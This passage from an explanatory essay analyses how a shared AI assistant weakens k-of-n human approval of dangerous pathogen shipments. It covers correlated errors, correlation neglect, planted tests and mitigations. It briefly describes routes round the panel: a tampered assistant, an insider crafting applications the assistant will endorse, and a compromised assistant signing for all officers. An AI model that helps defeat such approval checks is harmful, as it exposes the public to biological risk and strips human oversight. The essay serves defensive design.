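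People may also follow an AI's advice less often when they feel personally responsible for the decision. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, people with a single adviser changed their answer to match it in 33% of disagreements about reoffending and 54% of those about income. The researchers had reminded participants that decisions about reoffending have serious consequences, and one participant wrote that they couldn't let the AI take responsibility. But when all three advisers in a panel were wrong about a defendant, people abandoned a correct answer more often than they kept it.

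Participants in the experiments risked a few cents, while an officer who signs for a dangerous shipment risks losing a career or being prosecuted. Small payments made people somewhat more careful, and the threat of prosecution may have a much larger effect. It could also make officers less careful if they believe that following the assistant's advice will protect them from blame.

### Why they might follow more often

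An officer will probably see an assistant make errors much less often than the participants did. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, and the one in the film experiments was almost always wrong. If a real assistant favours only 2% of harmful requests, an officer may go years without catching a serious error. The students who followed bad advice most often in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues had seen the AI give only four correct answers, and nobody has run a comparable test after 400.

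An officer may also have a queue of requests that the assistant has already summarised, while the participants had a handful of questions and nothing else to do. Checking the original documents takes time, and it seems less worthwhile each time a summary turns out to be accurate.

The experiments used older models too, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Newer assistants make fewer mistakes, which lowers e, the share of harmful requests they favour. But if they also explain their mistakes more convincingly, the follow rate will rise. If e falls from 2% to 1% while the follow rate rises from 0.58 to 0.8, the risk that a single officer approves a harmful request falls from 2.1% to 1.8%, but the risk that all three do rises from 0.38% to 0.51%.

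## What unanimous approval proves

The technician who opens the freezer and an auditor who reviews the shipment a year later both see three signatures on a form. Neither can tell directly whether the request was sound, so the approvals are their evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how the officers came to agree.

### Approvals as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. For three approvals it is

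P(all three approve | sound) / P(all three approve | harmful)

Suppose each officer independently approves a sound request with probability 0.95, so all three approve 86% of sound requests. Suppose also that approvals of harmful requests follow the shared-adviser model with e = 0.02, f = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.01, so each officer wrongly approves 2.58% of them. The table shows how strongly a given number of approvals, with no refusals, supports the request being sound rather than harmful.

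| Approvals | Officers err independently | Officers share the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 to 1 | 37 to 1 |
| 2 | 1,360 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| 3 | 50,000 to 1 | 84 to 1 |
| 5 | 68 million to 1 | 118 to 1 |

Each independent approval multiplies the ratio by 37. When the approvers share an assistant, the second approval roughly doubles the ratio and the third raises it by a fifth.

The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence, and the weights of independent observations add up. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, shows that correlated observations add less. By this measure, the three officers who share the assistant provide about 1.2 times as much evidence as one officer.

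To get from the ratio to a probability, the auditor also needs to know how common harmful requests are. If one request in 100 is harmful, the odds that a request is sound are 99 to 1 before anyone signs. Three independent approvals raise the odds to about 5 million to 1. Three approvals from officers who share the assistant raise them to about 8,300 to 1, which is still good enough for most purposes. But if the auditor is investigating whether someone tampered with the assistant, the relevant harmful requests are those the assistant was certain to favour. All three officers approve 51% of those, so unanimous approval is only 1.7 times as likely for a sound request as for one of these harmful ones.

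### The paradox of unanimity

Sometimes more agreement should make an observer less confident. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show this in *Too good to be true* with an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of people. Drawing on an earlier experiment, they assume that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. They also assume that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness in a biased parade picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

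If half of all suspects are guilty, their formula gives these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

| Witnesses, all in agreement | No parade is biased | 1% of parades are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 59% |

In a fair parade, each witness misses a guilty suspect nearly half the time, so all ten would pick the suspect only about once in 700 parades. In a biased parade, all ten do so 35% of the time. So although bias is rare, ten identifications in a row mostly show that the parade was biased, and identifications from a biased parade are not evidence of guilt. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

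Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him. Their model suggests that the rule was statistically sound, though they acknowledge that the judges talked to one another and so did not vote independently.

Confidence falls only if the fault is hidden and affects all the witnesses together. The fault must also produce agreement more reliably than the truth does. Here it leads 90% of witnesses to identify the suspect, while only 52% would identify a guilty suspect in a fair parade. If that 52% were 95%, each further identification would keep raising confidence. Finally, the faulty identifications must carry no information about guilt. If they carried a little, confidence would drop at first and then climb again as the weak evidence accumulated.

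The laboratory's figures don't meet the second condition, because each officer approves sound requests 95% of the time and follows bad advice only 80% of the time. Contentious requests might meet it. Suppose officers usually argue about a certain kind of shipment, and each approves only 60% of the sound requests. Two approvals then favour the request being sound by 28 to 1, three by 21 to 1 and five by 12 to 1. An auditor therefore has reason to ask why everyone agreed about such a shipment.

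That calculation assumes the officers still judge sound requests separately. If they follow the assistant on those too, they will agree about sound and harmful requests alike, and the ratio will level off instead of falling. Gunn and colleagues give another example of this kind of limit. Encryption software often tests whether a number is prime by repeating a check that misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. The calculated chance of error after sixty-four repetitions is almost zero, but it leaves out the possibility that a stray change to one bit of the computer's memory could make every repetition give the same wrong answer. Over a month, that is more than a trillion trillion times as likely as the calculated error. Engineers can reduce this risk with error-correcting memory, but not with more repetitions.

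Unanimity is still reassuring when the approvers learned about the request by separate routes. Suppose two officers who use the same assistant have approved a request, and their approvals favour "sound" by 70 to 1. A third approval from someone who also uses the assistant raises that ratio to 84 to 1. If the third officer instead works without AI and wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests, nearly four times the others' rate, the ratio rises to 665 to 1. Agreement between imperfect advisers can also be informative in practice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, predictions were highly accurate when all five AI advisers agreed.

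### How often independent officers should disagree

Independent people who sometimes make mistakes will sometimes disagree, so a record with too little disagreement is a warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much to expect. If each of three advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, then

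P(they are not unanimous) = 1 − p³ − q³

For officers who correctly approve 95% of sound requests, this is 14%. At a laboratory that handles 100 requests a year, nearly all of them sound, the officers should therefore disagree on about 14.

For panels of four or more, Sasahara and colleagues count only splits with at least two advisers on each side, because a lone dissenter may have made a mistake. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would split this way on 61% of questions, even though their majority would almost always be right.

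They call a shortfall from the expected rate of split votes a dissent deficit. In their simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, independent advisers split on 95% of questions, while advisers with moderately correlated underlying scores (0.5) split on 63%. The same correlation raised the chance that all 14 were wrong from one in 20 million to about one in 66. Nobody has tested the method on real panels, and it can miss dependence. Sasahara and colleagues construct a four-member panel that has positively correlated errors but splits more often than an independent panel would (40% against 26%).

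A deficit also doesn't identify its cause. Suppose nine in ten sound requests are so simple that every officer approves them, and each officer independently has an even chance of approving the tenth. Each officer still approves 95% of sound requests, but they disagree on only 7.5%, even though they share no adviser. Sasahara and colleagues therefore recommend grouping questions by difficulty and allowing for differences in accuracy before treating a deficit as a sign of dependence.

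### What the laboratory's records can show

The laboratory needs to know how each officer judged each request before the officers discussed it. A 3-of-5 system that closes a request after the third consent loses part of this information. With complete records of about 120 requests, the laboratory would have an 80% chance of noticing that disagreement had fallen from 14% to 7%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

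However, these records mostly cover sound requests, and the danger comes from harmful ones. In the first table above, both groups of officers judge sound requests separately, so officers within each group would disagree on 14% of them. The two groups' records would look almost the same, although three approvals are worth 50,000 to 1 from one group and 84 to 1 from the other. A dissent deficit is a reason to investigate, but a normal amount of dissent doesn't show that wrongful approvals are independent.

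Real harmful requests are too rare for anyone to learn from them whether the officers' approvals are independent. If the laboratory receives one a year, officers who share the assistant will all approve one about once a century. Independent officers with the same individual records would do so about once in 58,000 years.

### Planted test requests

The laboratory can gather its own evidence by planting invented harmful requests as tests, which officers handle as if they were real. Someone outside the panel stops the shipment if all three approve. The next table shows how many tests it would take to support different conclusions at 95% confidence.

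| Aim | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one joint approval, if the true rate is 1.02% | About 290 |
| Show that the joint rate is below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000, with no joint approvals |
| Show that it is as low as independence implies | About 174,000, with no joint approvals |

Detecting dependence is much easier than ruling it out. A single joint approval in 290 tests would be strong evidence of dependence, because independent officers would have only a 0.5% chance of producing one in that many tests. But even 290 tests is nearly three times the laboratory's yearly workload.

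A less demanding method measures the two parts of the risk separately. The laboratory can run 3,000 invented harmful requests through the assistant without involving the officers, which would estimate e to within about half a percentage point. It can then give the officers 50 harmful requests with false advice to approve them. At a follow rate of 0.8, all three officers would approve about 26 of the 50. Combining the two measurements would give a joint approval rate of roughly 0.6% to 1.6%, which is precise enough to reject independence.

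This estimate depends on how closely the tests resemble real cases. The false advice in the tests may be more or less convincing than the assistant's real mistakes, and an attacker would choose a request unlike any of the tests. With fifty tests a year, a third of the requests would be harmful, and officers who noticed this might become more careful than usual.

Having AI models play the officers would allow far more tests but could give the wrong answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared AI groups with 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken. The human groups reached full agreement 51% of the time, groups of AI chat models 85%, and groups of reasoning models 96%.

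### Whether people discount opinions from one source

An auditor who knew that one assistant had advised all three officers could give their agreement less weight. Several experiments suggest that many people would not, even if they knew. Economists call this correlation neglect, the tendency to treat several opinions from one source as separate pieces of evidence.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent, imprecise estimate. One group saw all four. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged that estimate with a different computer's. This group knew how the reports worked, and could recover each hidden estimate by doubling the report and subtracting the first computer's estimate. Anyone who averaged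 the four numbers they saw gave the first computer 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

On a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (none), the typical participant who saw the averaged reports scored 0.68. Enke and Zimmermann found that tripling the payments made almost no difference (0.65) and that people did not improve over ten rounds. In a simpler version of the task, the typical score was 0. Pointing people towards the correlation also greatly reduced the bias, so the main difficulty seems to be noticing the problem. In a 2013 working paper, Enke and Zimmermann found the same bias when people read two newspaper articles with related forecasts of German economic growth.

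Correlation neglect doesn't appear in every setting. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) asked people to value a lottery after they had watched the results of that lottery and a related one, and found no evidence of the kind of neglect it tested for.

Opinions may be harder to correct for than numbers. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 people read fictional news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read a single optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article. On a 100-point scale, confidence that the economy would improve was 15 points higher in the four-expert group than in the single-article group, and 13 points higher in the group that read the same expert cited four times.

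Most participants could remember which experts the articles had cited, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition. It might still have been reasonable to trust an expert whom four journalists had chosen to quote. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with essays by students, who had no expertise, and got nearly the same result.

The illusion mostly disappeared when the claim was about something a person could see. When articles reported a bear at a school, four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but one witness quoted four times raised it by only 4. If officers explain their approvals by saying "we all think the institute is reliable", their claim resembles those in the articles on the economy. "One of us telephoned the institute" is closer to the reports of the bear, and colleagues are more likely to notice that only one person made the call.

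Later studies have had mixed results. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims, and most were insensitive to whether the people who agreed had used the same sources. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, reports that 23% of participants in that study consistently preferred independent agreement. In the second paper's own two experiments, people read up to ten social media posts about genetically modified crops. The first few posts had a similar effect whether they cited one expert or several. After that, posts citing new experts kept raising people's confidence, but further posts citing the same expert did not. An approval panel of three falls in the range where the number of experts made little difference.

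It is even harder to recognise that agreement can be a warning. In *Too Good to be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2020) planned an experiment in which people would guess whether the correct answer was red or blue, either alone or in groups of three. The signals they received could be correlated, so too many signals of one colour could point to the wrong answer. According to the abstract of the published study, people performed poorly overall, and groups did about as well as individuals. An audit committee may therefore be no better than a single auditor at spotting suspicious agreement.

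### An approver who sees two signatures

Suppose the security officer reviews a request last, without using AI, and sees that the scientific director and the biosafety officer have both consented. She doesn't know that the assistant briefed both of them. If she assumes they judged separately, she will think their consents favour "sound" by about 1,360 to 1, when the correct figure is 70 to 1.

She can correct much of this error without being sure that her colleagues relied on the same assistant. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that they did, the figure falls to about 480 to 1. If she thinks the chance is 50%, it falls to about 130 to 1. The effect is this large because two officers who share the assistant both approve a harmful request about 19 times as often as two who judge separately.

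The difference matters most when she has found a problem herself. Suppose the delivery address doesn't match the official register, and she estimates that this is 200 times as common among harmful requests as among sound ones. The chance that the request is harmful is then about 1 in 670 if her colleagues judged separately, but about 1 in 36 if they shared the assistant. Few people would approve sending a dangerous pathogen at the higher risk.

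The order of the signatures could make her more confident than she should be. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment with several AI agents, suggests that agreement which builds up gradually can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added information. If she had read the assistant's briefing too, her favourable impression would come partly from the same source as her colleagues' approvals. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a similar mistake, in which a person treats agreement between her view and an AI's as independent confirmation and so counts their shared evidence twice.

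She would learn more by asking her colleagues what they checked, and how, than from their signatures. But even if she judges correctly how much their approvals show, she should be wary of approving because of them. The 3-of-3 rule already requires those two approvals, and her review is meant to catch a request that both colleagues wrongly approved. If she signs because they did, she won't catch those requests.

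## Keeping the benefit of AI advice without the shared failure

The strongest argument for letting every officer use the same assistant is that it may make each of them more accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 70 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references such as PubMed, 82% when they answered first and then revised with an AI, and 85% when they could use the AI from the start. The AI mainly helped them avoid their worst results.

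Shared advice can save lives too. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in which one AI system read electrocardiograms and warned the physicians about patients at high risk of death. In the group with warnings, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group.

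A laboratory would need a good reason to ban such a tool. But in both trials one doctor made each decision, so there was no second or third signature that a shared error could weaken.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the algorithm works normally and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

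In one hiring model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

If both firms use the same algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have given it a new assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After filling the first, the committee can take the next name on its list or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates again. Under their assumptions, meeting again produces a better hire on average.

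The proof needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then at some level of accuracy each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

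The loss is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and there is none under one standard model of ranking. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms each choosing advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of advice would achieve. This holds if no candidate has negative value and every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

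That reassuring limit doesn't apply to a k-of-n rule. Each firm makes its own hire, so the firms' losses add up, whereas three officers make one decision together. Their protection comes from multiplying their error rates, so losing independence can increase the risk many times over.

The result about incentives does carry over. An officer whose manager judges officers only on their individual records has a strong incentive to use the assistant, even if the panel would be safer without it.

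### The answer depends on how people erred before

Suppose each officer wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests without AI. If the officers share an assistant that favours 2% of harmful requests, each officer's error rate falls by almost half, to 2.58%. This calculation uses the earlier follow rate of 0.8 and assumes that each officer wrongly approves 1% of the harmful requests the assistant doesn't favour.

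Under a 3-of-3 rule, the officers who share the assistant let through 1,024 harmful requests in 100,000. That is an improvement only if the same officers erred together more often before they shared it. The table uses the THERP levels of dependence from nuclear safety analysis.

| Dependence between officers without AI | Harmful requests approved by all three without AI, per 100,000 | Effect of the shared assistant |
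|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.5 | 82 times worse |
| Low | 48 | 22 times worse |
| Moderate | 172 | 6 times worse |
| High | 1,378 | 26% better |

In this model, the assistant starts to help when the correlation between the officers' unaided errors exceeds about 0.42.

People who defend shared advice can object that human approvers also share influences that lead them to make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the term "generative substrate" for the training data, base model and other upstream influences on an AI's errors. Officers may similarly have attended the same courses and absorbed the same assumptions about which institutes are reputable, so it would be unfair to compare the assistant with three perfectly independent people.

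Good evidence supports this objection. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine decisions in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, forecasting and criminal rearrest. In five of them, after allowing for accuracy, two people's decisions were more closely related than a person's and a machine's. In the rearrest data, the person's and machine's decisions were slightly more closely related.

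However, the machines in those datasets judged the cases separately. The result is a reason to count an AI's opinion alongside people's, but little reason to have the AI advise them all. An adviser can pass its errors to people who would not have made them alone.

The comparison also depends on how correlated the officers' own errors are. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for errors among members of a human crowd. The shared assistant would make the 3-of-3 rule about ten times as bad if the officers' correlation were 0.1, and about twice as bad if it were 0.3. That range comes from forecasting, and the errors of officers with identical training might be more correlated. Even at high dependence, the assistant's advantage may be smaller than in the table, because the officers would probably still err together on requests where its advice was sound. Applying high dependence to those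 errors as well gives 1,274 in 100,000, only 8% better than having no AI.

### One required approver outside the shared AI

The laboratory can let two officers use the assistant and require the consent of a third who doesn't. Suppose this outsider also wrongly approves 2.58% of harmful requests, independently of the assistant. The chance that all three approve is

(0.02 × 0.8² + 0.98 × 0.01²) × 0.0258 = 0.00033

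This is about 31 times safer than relying on three officers who share the assistant. Adding seven officers who use it, and requiring all ten to consent, would reduce the risk only to about 0.002. The laboratory would need 19 such officers to do better than two officers and an outsider.

An officer who doesn't use the assistant can make the panel safer even if he makes more mistakes than his colleagues. If he wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, the panel approves about 0.064% of them, one-sixteenth as many as if he used the assistant. But a manager comparing the three officers' records would see that he makes nearly twice as many mistakes as either colleague, and might tell him to start using it.

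The calculation assumes that requests which fool the assistant are no harder than usual for the outsider, but they may well be harder. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which a person and an AI judged the same cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with the AI 53% of the time. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, so these tasks were much harder than the laboratory's, but the result shows that people working without AI can still make the same mistakes as the AI.

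What matters is therefore how often the outsider approves the harmful requests that the assistant favours.

| Outsider's error rate on harmful requests the assistant favours | Harmful requests approved by all three, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 2.58% (independent) | 33 |
| 10% | 128 |
| 25% | 320 |
| 53% | 678 |
| 80% (same as an officer who uses the assistant) | 1,024 |

Ghanem proposes a ratio that could measure this. It divides a checker's miss rate on flaws the AI produced by the checker's miss rate on flaws planted without the AI. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The laboratory's equivalent is the outsider's error rate on harmful requests the assistant favours, divided by his error rate on harmful requests chosen without regard to the assistant. An outsider with error rates of 25% and 2.58% would have a ratio of nearly 10, and the laboratory could detect this by planting test requests.

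The rule also has to require the outsider's consent specifically, or his colleagues can approve a request without him. Under a 2-of-3 rule, replacing one AI user with an independent outsider reduces the risk only from 1.82% to 1.36%. Requiring two consents, one of them his, reduces it to 0.1%.

Keeping someone away from AI advice takes effort. Marcoccia and colleagues note that such advice increasingly reaches people unasked, through search summaries, writing assistants and autocomplete. Someone who searches the web for an institute may read an AI's assessment of it before opening its website. Ghanem points out that even two organisations with separate staff, managers and budgets can satisfy a verification standard's definition of independence while using the same model.

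The laboratory also gives up whatever the outsider would have learned from the assistant. It needs a deputy who works without the assistant too. Otherwise, a colleague who uses it will fill in the first time the outsider goes on holiday.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Officers who use AI can still form their own opinion by reading the file and recording a verdict before they see what the assistant recommends. This prevents the recommendation from becoming the starting point for their judgement, a bias psychologists call anchoring.

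In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged defendants from witness statements. In the last of three cases, the AI contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the first group saw the AI's assessment and could choose a final verdict. Their accuracy fell to 43%. The group that saw the AI first scored 34% at the same stage, and the difference could easily be chance. But only 10 of the 74 people in the first group ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, and an officer with that much doubt might still refuse a shipment.

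Officers are most likely to abandon a recorded opinion when they are unsure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 trials in which 27 people first gave a different answer from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when most confident.

The laboratory could keep more of the benefit by letting officers who had read the advice change their first verdict from an approval to a refusal, but not from a refusal to an approval. The advice could then stop harmful requests that all three officers had first approved, and errors in it could not add approvals. If the officers' unaided errors were independent, at most 12.5 harmful requests in 100,000 would get through. However, good advice could no longer correct an officer's mistaken refusal of a sound request.

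Experts also resist good advice once they have committed to an answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer on the cases, but were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

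The assistant should not see the officer's verdict either. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had those answers, compared with 3% when it didn't have them.

People can quickly stop following the procedure. In the same trial, 6 of the 43 doctors who had to answer first broke the instructions at least once, for example by leaving their own answers out of what they gave the AI, even with a member of the research team running the session. An officer with a long queue could click "approve" in the first box just to see the advice. Software can enforce the order of the steps, but someone has to check whether officers are reading the file between steps. The procedure also doesn't help the biosafety officer, whose standards had slipped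 before the request arrived.

### Counting the AI's verdict separately

Another option is to treat the AI as a separate judge whose advice nobody sees. *Beyond AI advice* tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each judge a case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Across more than 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets, having an independent second person judge the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed was more accurate in every dataset than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When the AI was correct and contradicted a person's own answer, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

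For dangerous approvals, the most important result is that the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong. This was because people who had already given a correct answer kept it 80% of the time against wrong advice, while the second person in the tree rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time. The tree still did better on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases, where the tree was about 10 points more accurate. A laboratory that cares mainly about the AI's rare errors should not copy the tree unchanged, especially since it lets a request through with one human approval if the AI agrees.

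The laboratory could keep the separation but change how it combines the verdicts. Three officers would judge without advice, and the AI would have to approve the request as well. An extra veto can't let through a harmful request that the officers would have stopped, unless they become less careful because of it. If the officers had high dependence and let through 1,378 harmful requests in 100,000, an AI that approved 2% of those would reduce the total to about 28. Even if it approved half of them, the total would halve.

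Treating the AI's objections as final means that more sound requests are refused. If each officer independently refuses 5% of sound requests and the AI opposes 10%, the share refused rises from 14% to 23%. The laboratory could send the AI's objections to another reviewer instead, but that takes staff. In the ten datasets, the hybrid confirmation tree needed its second person in 20% to 49% of cases. If the AI gives a probability, the laboratory can also adjust the cut-off for a positive verdict. *The hybrid confirmation tree* shows that moving this cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other.

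This arrangement can turn back into shared advice without anyone deciding it should. If the approval system displays the AI's verdict while officers are still working, they will start to read it. Social loafing is also a risk if officers know the AI will check every request.

### Checking original records on another channel

A check on a separate channel uses a source that neither the assistant nor the applicant controls, such as the official register of licences or a telephone call to the institute. The Bybit signers had no such check. Ghanem argues more generally that a fixed test, such as a program that applies explicit rules, doesn't share an AI model's blind spots for the types of fault the test covers. This argument is based on how the checks work, and experiments on approval panels have yet to show how much they help.

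If 70% of the harmful requests that fool the assistant contain a false fact that the register would reveal, and the officer who checks the register catches 95% of those, the 3-of-3 risk falls from 1,024 in 100,000 to about 343. Adding a fourth officer who used the assistant would reduce it only to 819. The check would not catch the other 30%, because an officer cannot determine from the register or a telephone call whether a truthful institute has a good reason to want the pathogen.

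The check takes a few minutes, or longer if nobody answers the telephone. It becomes useless if the officer asks the assistant to search the register and reads only the assistant's summary, or calls the number printed on the application. After a hundred checks without a problem, the officer may tick the box from habit. Requiring the name of the person who answered, or a copy of the register entry, makes it harder to skip the check. The check also fails if the assistant's error came from the register itself, for example because the register lists an expired licence as valid.

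### Withholding colleagues' votes

Hiding each officer's verdict until all of them have recorded one stops them from following whoever signs first. Tsuchiya and Baba note that pressure to conform can let a majority's advice dominate a decision.

Suppose officers who can't see one another's votes each approve a harmful request with probability 0.8 when the assistant recommends it. If the second officer's probability rises to 0.9 after seeing one signature, and the third's to 0.95 after seeing two, the panel lets through 1,368 harmful requests in 100,000 instead of 1,024. Hiding the votes is worthwhile and has almost no downside, but it doesn't reduce the assistant's own influence on the officers.

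Officers should still be able to share facts. The system could show that someone phoned the institute, and what the institute said, without showing how that officer voted. Votes may not stay secret in practice, because officers talk in the corridor and an automatic reminder that a request is "waiting only for you" reveals that the others have finished. If a single refusal closes a request, the reminder also reveals that the others approved.

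Using all of these measures for every request would take a lot of time. Google advises organisations to classify access by risk, because controls on people take engineering time and reduce productivity. The laboratory could require an outside approver and a telephone call for dangerous pathogens, and let officers use the assistant freely for harmless samples.

### What still works when every officer follows the AI

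Even if none of these measures succeeds and the officers' judgements depend entirely on the assistant, the k-of-n rule protects the laboratory from anyone who controls only one officer's account. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each officer's credentials, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing all three is one in a million, regardless of the quality of the advice the officers receive.

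Companies such as Snowflake sell multi-party authorization largely to keep one employee's mistake from causing damage. *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat*, documentation from the data-protection company Commvault, describes careless employees as a greater source of data loss than malicious ones, with phishing emails the most common route. Under multi-party authorization, a deletion started by accident or with a stolen password has to wait for someone else's approval.

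A dishonest officer who wants to sell a vial can't release it alone, so he has to bribe or deceive his colleagues. Deceiving them is much easier if they follow the assistant, because he only has to write an application that the assistant will recommend approving. Requiring several approvers therefore still protects against a lone insider who tries to bypass the other officers, but much less against one who can influence the advice they receive.

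All of this assumes the assistant can't sign. If the officers connect it to their accounts so that it can submit routine approvals for them, one compromised assistant could supply all three signatures.
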